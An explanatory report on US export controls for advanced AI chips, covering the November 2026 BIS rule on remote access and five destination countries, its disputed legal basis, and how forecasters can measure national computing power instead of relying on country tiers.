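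Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, need no licence under this part of the rule, but their suppliers must report monthly on the parties, the destination, the product, the quantity and its TPP. Together with the licence applications, these reports should give BIS much of the list of importers that Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for in December.

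The two controls apply separately, and a shipment can fall under both:

| Data centre | Computing power rented to Chinese companies | Licence for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish-owned, in Poland | None | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 15,000 B200s | Yes, because of the customers |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
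| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No, but monthly reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customers |

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Officials can therefore change the list quickly, without meeting a published numerical standard. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

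A third part of the rule deals with companies that design their own advanced chips and pay a foundry such as TSMC to make them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and it removed some of the ways a manufacturer could show otherwise when the designer or its parent company is based in a country subject to licence requirements. Manufacturers also need a licence to ship such chips to any destination for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Israel no longer faces the cap on buying chips, but it is outside the groups of countries whose companies can qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for its designers.

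### What BIS removed and kept

BIS formally deleted the country tiers and their allocations. It also removed the licence exceptions for tier 1 buyers and small orders, the National and Universal versions of the Data Center VEU programme, and ECCN 4E091, including its rule for models trained abroad. Closed model weights no longer have their own control category. The government can still restrict a particular model, because the powers behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic do not depend on 4E091.

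The November rule keeps a less visible part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS had extended that rule to every destination in January 2025, so that a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip stayed under American law wherever it went. BIS needs this reach to regulate a chip that travels from Taiwan to a data centre in Brazil without passing through the United States. The November rule also keeps a licence exception for companies that manufacture and assemble computing equipment, and the general VEU programme that predates the data-centre version.

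### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing power exports none of these. BIS has also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but which has not become law. That support suggests that existing law may not give BIS this power, though an agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

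BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments of chips, because export law has long required licences for goods that the exporter knows will go to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. Requiring a licence for shipments to data centres with large Chinese customers applies the same principle, even though the use is a service.

For chips already abroad, BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. On this view, a data centre transfers its chips when it starts serving a large Chinese customer, even if the chips stay where they are. The definition supports BIS, but a court could still question whether the statute lets an agency treat a new rental contract as a movement of goods.

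The legal basis for requiring a licence is weakest for data centres that had Chinese customers before the rule. They have to obtain a licence within 90 days, even though they may not have received new chips or changed how they use the old ones. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

BIS also said that its 2023 licence requirement had always covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and that violators should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on earlier deployments "contestable". The May 2025 policy statement supports the critics. It dealt with Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, but BIS warned there about weapons and military intelligence, not about how much of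 a data centre a Chinese company used. An operator who read it carefully would have had little reason to think that renting 60% of a building to a Chinese company required a licence.

### Support and objections

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between departments. Lawyers had been expecting some version of the rule for a while.

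John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

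When BIS issued its Huawei guidance in May 2025, China warned that companies following it might break Chinese law against foreign sanctions. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, considers what would happen if Beijing responded the same way again. A Singaporean data centre might then violate Chinese law if it dropped its Chinese customers, but would violate American law if it kept them without a licence.

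The governments on the new list reacted cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply. Singapore's ministries said they were exploring ways to help the country's companies get "trusted access", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the US check companies there. He also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The article puts Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at 22% and the share of chips used there at 1%. The new requirement depends on where the chips go, so it should affect chips used in Singapore more directly than those only recorded as sales there, though Wong expected the country to lose some of the trade that passes through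 it.

Local companies have a stronger complaint than their governments have made. A Thai telecoms company now needs a licence to install its own chips in Bangkok, even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American cloud company next door does not. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said he expected new projects to be delayed by months and lenders to wait until buyers could say when their chips would arrive. He thought firms renting from American providers would notice less disruption. The exemption for American companies may therefore push computing in these countries towards American owners. BIS can argue that American companies are easier to inspect and punish, but the exemption does not depend on how well a particular company checks its customers.

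### The three schemes compared

The November rule has two rows in the table because its two main controls classify different things. The entries for the draft are based on press reports.

| | Whom or what it classifies | Unit | Threshold | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule | Countries, in three groups, and buyers by headquarters | TPP bought or installed | 26.9 million a year per small buyer; 790 million per tier 2 country; 633 million to 5,064 million per National VEU; 7% and 25% for Universal VEUs | Free purchase in tier 1; approval up to the cap in tier 2; presumption of denial in tier 3 |
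| Draft withdrawn in March 2026 | Installations by size, in nearly all countries | GB300 chips | 1,000; 200,000 for one company in one country | Licence for nearly all exports, with stricter review at each step |
| November 2026 rule, data centres | A data centre's customers by headquarters | TPP that tier 3 companies can use | 12 million at one site or linked sites | No licence up to the threshold; case-by-case review above it |
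| November 2026 rule, five countries | Destinations, and recipients by headquarters | None | Any quantity of covered chips | Case-by-case review; no licence for American-owned recipients if suppliers report |

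## Using country tiers as a variable in forecasts

A country's tier recorded how American law treated most sales of advanced chips to it. The tier did not measure what forecasters usually want to know, such as how much computing power the country will have or what its companies will be able to do with AI. Forecasters may be tempted to use it as a substitute because it is easy to look up and every country has one.

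### Four quantities behind one label

"The spread of AI to Malaysia" can refer to at least four quantities:

- what American law permits buyers there to obtain;
- how much computing power is installed there;
- who can use that computing power, and what people there can rent elsewhere;
- which models people there can run.

A tier roughly describes the permission and nothing else. In every case so far, the permission has differed from at least one of the others.

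Poland was allowed 50,000 H100-equivalents but had only about 5,000 advanced GPUs, so its tier overstated its hardware about tenfold. The tier also understated Polish access to chips, because a Warsaw start-up could have rented them in Frankfurt.

In the UAE, G42 received permission in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. A year later it was still unclear how many G42 had running. In Malaysia the chips had arrived, but people in the industry said that about half of the country's data-centre capacity served the Chinese market.

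Access to models can change without any chips moving. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, users in France and Brazil lost access on the same evening, although France had been in tier 1 and Brazil in tier 2. The US loosened its export rules for China in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for the H200, but by late February Nvidia had earned nothing from them.

The other three quantities can exceed what a country is permitted to import. Permission applies to new, lawful shipments, so it leaves out smuggled chips and those that arrived before the rule. A country with no AI chips can still use leading models through an API.

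### Measured computing power by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates each country's installed computing power from a database of large clusters that Epoch AI publishes. According to the database's documentation, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the compilers searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract the names of possible clusters from the articles, and then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand.

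The paper estimates that the database covers 10% to 20% of the world's computing power, so the actual amount is probably five to ten times the recorded figures. The last column applies that adjustment.

| Location | Recorded H100-equivalents, March 2025 | Adjusted for missing clusters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 4.3 to 8.5 million |
| China | 110,000 | 550,000 to 1.1 million |
| European Union | 50,000 | 250,000 to 500,000 |

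The adjustment is crude because coverage is uneven. The database includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems much better than company ones. It may therefore overstate the share of countries where public supercomputers make up a large part of the total. One newly discovered cluster can also change a small country's figure considerably.

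The Chinese numbers are weaker still. Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters from its public data and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that uses the data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Even the ratio between the two leading countries depends on the unit. The United States had about five times China's computing power measured at 16 bits, but almost eight times as much measured in H100-equivalents. The paper calculates H100-equivalents using the shortest number format that each chip supports, down to 8 bits.

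*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at Oxford, instead covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the market. It records where their AI chips are and the home countries of the data centres' owners and the chips' designers. It counts by cloud region, a group of connected data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training models.

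By this count, the EU had 27 regions with AI chips, slightly more than the United States (26) and China (22), but the United States had 17 times as much computing power as the EU by recorded performance. A region counts once whether it holds a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and the census leaves out private clusters and smaller local providers. The census is a good source for whether a company can rent AI chips in a given country, but it doesn't reliably show how many chips are there.

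An earlier paper by the same group, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. These categories are also coarse, but they describe installed chips, so a country's category can change when someone builds a data centre there, while its tier could change only when US officials revised the list.

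Careful estimates for a single country can differ widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk used two methods to estimate the computing power available to China, including chips rented abroad. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the analysts were confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the 2026 figure at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

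Careless use of the same data can produce much larger errors. UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as powerful as 123 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at a little over 15 million a few months later. The ranking comes from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which uses 746 clusters from Epoch AI's database. That database includes planned clusters, so the ranking probably counted the Abu Dhabi campus as if it were already running.

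### How well tiers predict installed computing power

On average, tier 1 countries had far more computing power than tier 2 countries. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS estimated that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that tier 1 as a whole had more than three quarters. Suppose the United States had 50%, its 18 tier 1 allies had 25%, China had 10% and about 120 tier 2 countries shared the remaining 15%. The average ally would then have had 1.4% of the world's capacity and the average tier 2 country about 0.13%, a ratio of 11 to 1.

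The ratio could be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves 18% for the allies and tier 2 together, compared with 40% in the example. The two sources measure different things, since data centre capacity includes power for chips that have not arrived yet.

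Predictions for individual countries are much worse. Tier 1 included the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, along with Germany, Japan and France, which Pilz and colleagues describe as playing marginal roles. Tier 3 included Haiti as well as China, which has more computing power than any country except the United States. Tier 2 included Bolivia as well as Brazil, which was the only South American country in the Oxford census with AI chips in a public cloud.

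Some of the correlation also comes from how BIS made the list. One of its criteria for tier 1 was a national "ecosystem" for using advanced AI, so countries with a lot of computing power were more likely to be included. A forecaster who already knows how much computing power a country had in 2024 would probably learn little about its later growth from its tier.

How quickly a data centre can get electricity may be a better predictor than a country's tier. The Carnegie Endowment modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that speed mattered more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price for power to open a year earlier. The United States and the UAE ranked highest, although the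 United States was in tier 1 and the UAE in tier 2.

Forecasters can also start from construction plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW and expects about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. The largest clusters it forecasts for 2031 include gigawatt-scale projects in France, which was in tier 1, and Portugal, which was capped. This method has its own bias, because companies cancel or delay many of the projects they announce.

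### A coding procedure

Social scientists who turn documents into data write down their rules before they start, so that two people coding the same country get the same answer. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, do this for national AI policies. They fix the set of documents and a cutoff date, define each score in advance, and record where they found no evidence. They also do not present lists of known computing facilities as national totals, because public sources are rarely complete.

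A similar procedure for computing power has six steps:

1. Choose a unit, including the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts 8-bit operations, while TPP uses whichever format gives the highest result, so 100,000 B300s are 354,000 H100-equivalents by TPP but only about 230,000 by Epoch AI's method.
2. Choose a stock (what is installed on a given day) or a flow (what arrives or receives a licence during a given period).
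3. Assign the chips to a country by their location, by the headquarters of their owner or by the headquarters of whoever uses them.
4. Set a threshold if the question has a yes-or-no answer, for example "at least 50,000 H100-equivalents".
5. Give an exact date, and say which version of the regulations applies and whether they count if nobody enforces them.
6. Name the source that will settle the question, and a second one in case the first disappears.

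The third step can change the result the most. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If a forecaster assigns computing power by the operator's headquarters instead of the data centre's location, nearly half of the foreign total moves to the United States, assuming that investment is a fair guide to computing power. Ownership does not show who uses the chips either, because most leading AI developers rent theirs.

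Even a careful forecaster would have got the sixth step wrong in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had just published a dashboard showing each tier 2 country's allocation and "TPP licensed to date", and had promised to update it regularly. It looked like an ideal source, although it would have excluded chips for VEUs. But BIS soon stopped enforcing the licence requirement for most of these countries, so the dashboard could not have kept a meaningful count.

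### Malaysia and the UAE at three dates

The table codes whether a buyer would have needed a licence under US law to receive 10,000 H100s. It reflects the rules as BIS applied them.

| Country and date | Tier in the regulations | Licence for a locally owned buyer? | Licence for an American-owned buyer? | National cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 31 January 2025 | 2 | No | No | Published, compliance due in May |
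| Malaysia, 30 June 2025 | 2 | No | No | Not enforced |
| Malaysia, 1 December 2026 | None | Yes | No, but monthly reports | None |
| UAE, 31 January 2025 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Published, compliance due in May |
| UAE, 30 June 2025 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not enforced |
| UAE, 1 December 2026 | None | Yes, except G42 and Core42 | No for eight listed companies, yes for others | None |

The tier column is the same for Malaysia and the UAE on all three dates, but the two countries were treated differently each time. The column is also misleading about changes in treatment. Malaysian companies began to need licences on the same day in November 2026 that Malaysia lost its tier, a change that could look like a relaxation in the column. The main change for the UAE came in July 2026, when both countries were still nominally in tier 2.

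A buyer with a Chinese parent company would have needed a licence in all six rows. Coding by headquarters would have captured that restriction, which the country's tier did not show.

Installed computing power is harder to code. Malaysia's data centres might have held 250,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, but that range depends on a guess that a quarter of their electricity went to AI chips. For the UAE, Microsoft's disclosures support a minimum of about 6,800. Entering the 300,000 planned for the campus's first 200 MW instead could overstate the UAE's installed computing power by a factor of more than 40. The entries for both countries in January and June 2025 should be "unknown", not zero.

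Malaysia probably meets a threshold of 50,000 in December 2026, while the UAE's status is unknown. At a threshold of 320,000, the most that one National VEU could have had, Malaysia is also uncertain because its range extends above and below that number.

Measuring a country's computing power by its chip imports can give a different result from measuring what is installed there. Malaysia's GPU imports from January to April 2025 were equivalent to about 258,000 H100s, roughly the low estimate for all the computing power installed there a year and a half later, but not all of the imported chips stayed in the country.

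Assigning computing power to the country of its users would move half of Malaysia's total to China, if the industry's claim about Chinese customers is right. Assigning it by company headquarters would make most of the UAE's planned chips American, since four fifths of the country's chip imports would go to American companies, according to Reuters. This method would not work for Megaspeed's chips, because it is not clear who ultimately owns the company.

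### A fixed cap and newer chips

BIS fixed the country allocation at 790 million TPP for three years, so the number of chips it covered would have fallen with each generation. CSIS calculated that a country could use it to buy 49,901 H100s, 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. To extend this to 2027, it assumed that chips double in performance every 1.9 years:

**13,192 ÷ 2^(2 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 6,400 chips**

With the 1.43-year doubling time from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the result is about 5,000.

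The cap would still allow the same computing power, and the newer chips would need less space and electricity. But the country would fall behind because other countries are also buying the new chips, without such a limit.

The largest training clusters are one way to measure this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists xAI's Colossus, in Tennessee, as the largest in March 2025, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, and projects later years from past growth. The comparison is approximate because the paper calculates these figures at 16-bit precision.

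| Date | Largest cluster | Country allocation as a share | National VEU limit as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 200,000 | 25% | 20% |
| June 2026 (projected) | 500,000 | 10% | 34% |
| June 2027 (projected) | 1,000,000 | 5% | 32% |

The country allocation falls by four fifths in just over two years, while the limit for a National VEU does not, because BIS scheduled quarterly increases. If the rule had stayed in place, it would have put increasing pressure on tier 2 buyers to seek VEU status, which was one of its aims.

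The projected clusters may be too small, because the paper assumes that the largest cluster's power use doubles about once a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Total supply has grown even faster, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. One country's allocation was already only about 0.3% of the world total in January 2026.

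The cap therefore tightens over the period a forecast covers. A variable for tier 2 membership would miss this because it stays constant, but a variable such as "allocation as a share of the largest cluster" would capture it.

### Policy as an uncertain variable

BIS said it was giving industry a "three-year roadmap" so that companies could plan, but it announced the rescission 118 days after publishing the rule. A scenario written in January 2025 that held the caps fixed until the end of 2027 would have been wrong within four months, before most companies had to comply with any part of the rule.

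A forecaster can avoid this by making separate forecasts of the policy and of what would happen under each version of it. Suppose that in January 2025 someone expected a country to have 150,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if BIS enforced the caps and 400,000 if it did not, and thought enforcement had a 40% chance:

**0.4 × 150,000 + 0.6 × 400,000 = 300,000**

The average is useful for comparing countries, but the forecaster did not expect a result near 300,000 under either policy. Publishing the two conditional forecasts and the 40% probability would be more informative. When BIS dropped the caps in May, readers could then have used only the higher forecast.

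The wording of a policy question also matters. "Will the United States rescind the Diffusion Rule by the end of 2025?" would have resolved as yes according to some news reports but no according to the Federal Register, where the tiers remained until November 2026. "Will BIS deny a licence because a country has reached its allocation?" would have been much harder to misread.

The caps never applied, but the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China has applied since 2023, through every later revision. A dataset that classified companies by headquarters would therefore have needed fewer changes than one that used country tiers.

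The November 2026 rule needs the same caution. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. It argues that the rule could reduce this significantly, but leaves open whether the rule will be enforced. If BIS does not enforce the rule, a forecast that treats its 12 million TPP threshold as a real limit on Chinese companies would repeat the mistake of January 2025.

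### Scoring predictions about the rule

Several predictions from 2025 about the rule's survival, replacement or effects can be checked. SemiAnalysis published predictions in January 2025, and CSIS made several in February. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* described what the industry expected after the rescission.

| Source | Prediction | Result |
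|---|---|---|
| BIS, January 2025 | The allocations give industry a three-year roadmap | Wrong: withdrawn after four months |
| BIS, January 2025 | The largest training clusters have about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 (implied by the National VEU limits) | Too low: Colossus had 200,000 by March |
| Dariusz Standerski, Polish deputy minister, 2025 | A new administration might redraw the map | Right, but he said only "might" |
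| CSIS, February 2025 | Huawei cannot replace Nvidia in the short term | Right for 2025 |
| CSIS, February 2025 | Newer chips will replace the H100 in 2025 | Right: under 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026 |
| CSIS, February 2025 | Tier 2 countries may jointly build their own mid-level AI technology | Cannot be scored: no date or measure |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | The rule may shift chips to large American cloud companies without reducing total shipments much | Cannot be scored: the rule never operated |
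| Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2025 | A replacement rule comes later in 2025, with possible controls on Malaysia and Thailand | Wrong date, right countries |

The hardware predictions were more accurate than the predictions about policy timing, but there are too few here to support a general rule. BIS's implied forecast may not have been wrong, because BIS may have analysed the clusters developers needed for a single training run, which could be smaller than the largest cluster in existence.

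SemiAnalysis's prediction shows how easily a conditional forecast can appear to come true. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The increase resembles the shift SemiAnalysis described, but it happened without the caps. The companies were spending heavily on chips anyway. If BIS had enforced the rule, many people would probably have credited it with the increase.

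ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million that Chinese companies would use remotely. If the remote share turns out much lower, the November 2026 rule could be the reason, so anyone scoring the forecast will need to know whether BIS enforced the rule.

### Why an unenforced cap provides no evidence of its effects

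Measuring a cap's effect requires comparing buyers who reached it with similar buyers who had no cap. This comparison is impossible because nobody reached a country allocation while BIS was prepared to refuse further licences.

The years after May 2025 are therefore weak evidence for either side. Malaysia's rapid growth does not prove that the caps would have failed, because no cap was in force. Huawei's small exports are inconclusive for the same reason.

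Purchases made without a cap show roughly how much countries wanted to buy. Malaysia's imports in early 2025, for example, suggest that the ordinary allocation would have been too small for its buyers. The rule's effect would have depended on whether those buyers applied for VEU status, rented chips in Japan, bought less or turned to smugglers, which the import figures don't show.

The surge in shipments to Malaysia before the compliance date may have been an effect of the rule, but buyers might also have been avoiding expected tariffs or meeting rising demand for AI. If they were stockpiling ahead of the cap, the surge would show how companies respond to a cap they expect. That can be the opposite of how they respond to a cap in force, because companies expecting a cap buy earlier than they otherwise would, before it limits their purchases.

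Enforcing the rule would have allowed better comparisons. Portugal was in tier 2 and Spain in tier 1, and both belong to the EU's single market. If Portugal had reached its allocation in 2026, a sudden gap between the two countries' data-centre construction would have been reasonable evidence of the cap's effect. But most buyers in either country could get chips without an American licence throughout 2025 and 2026, so any difference in how fast the two countries built data centres had some other cause.
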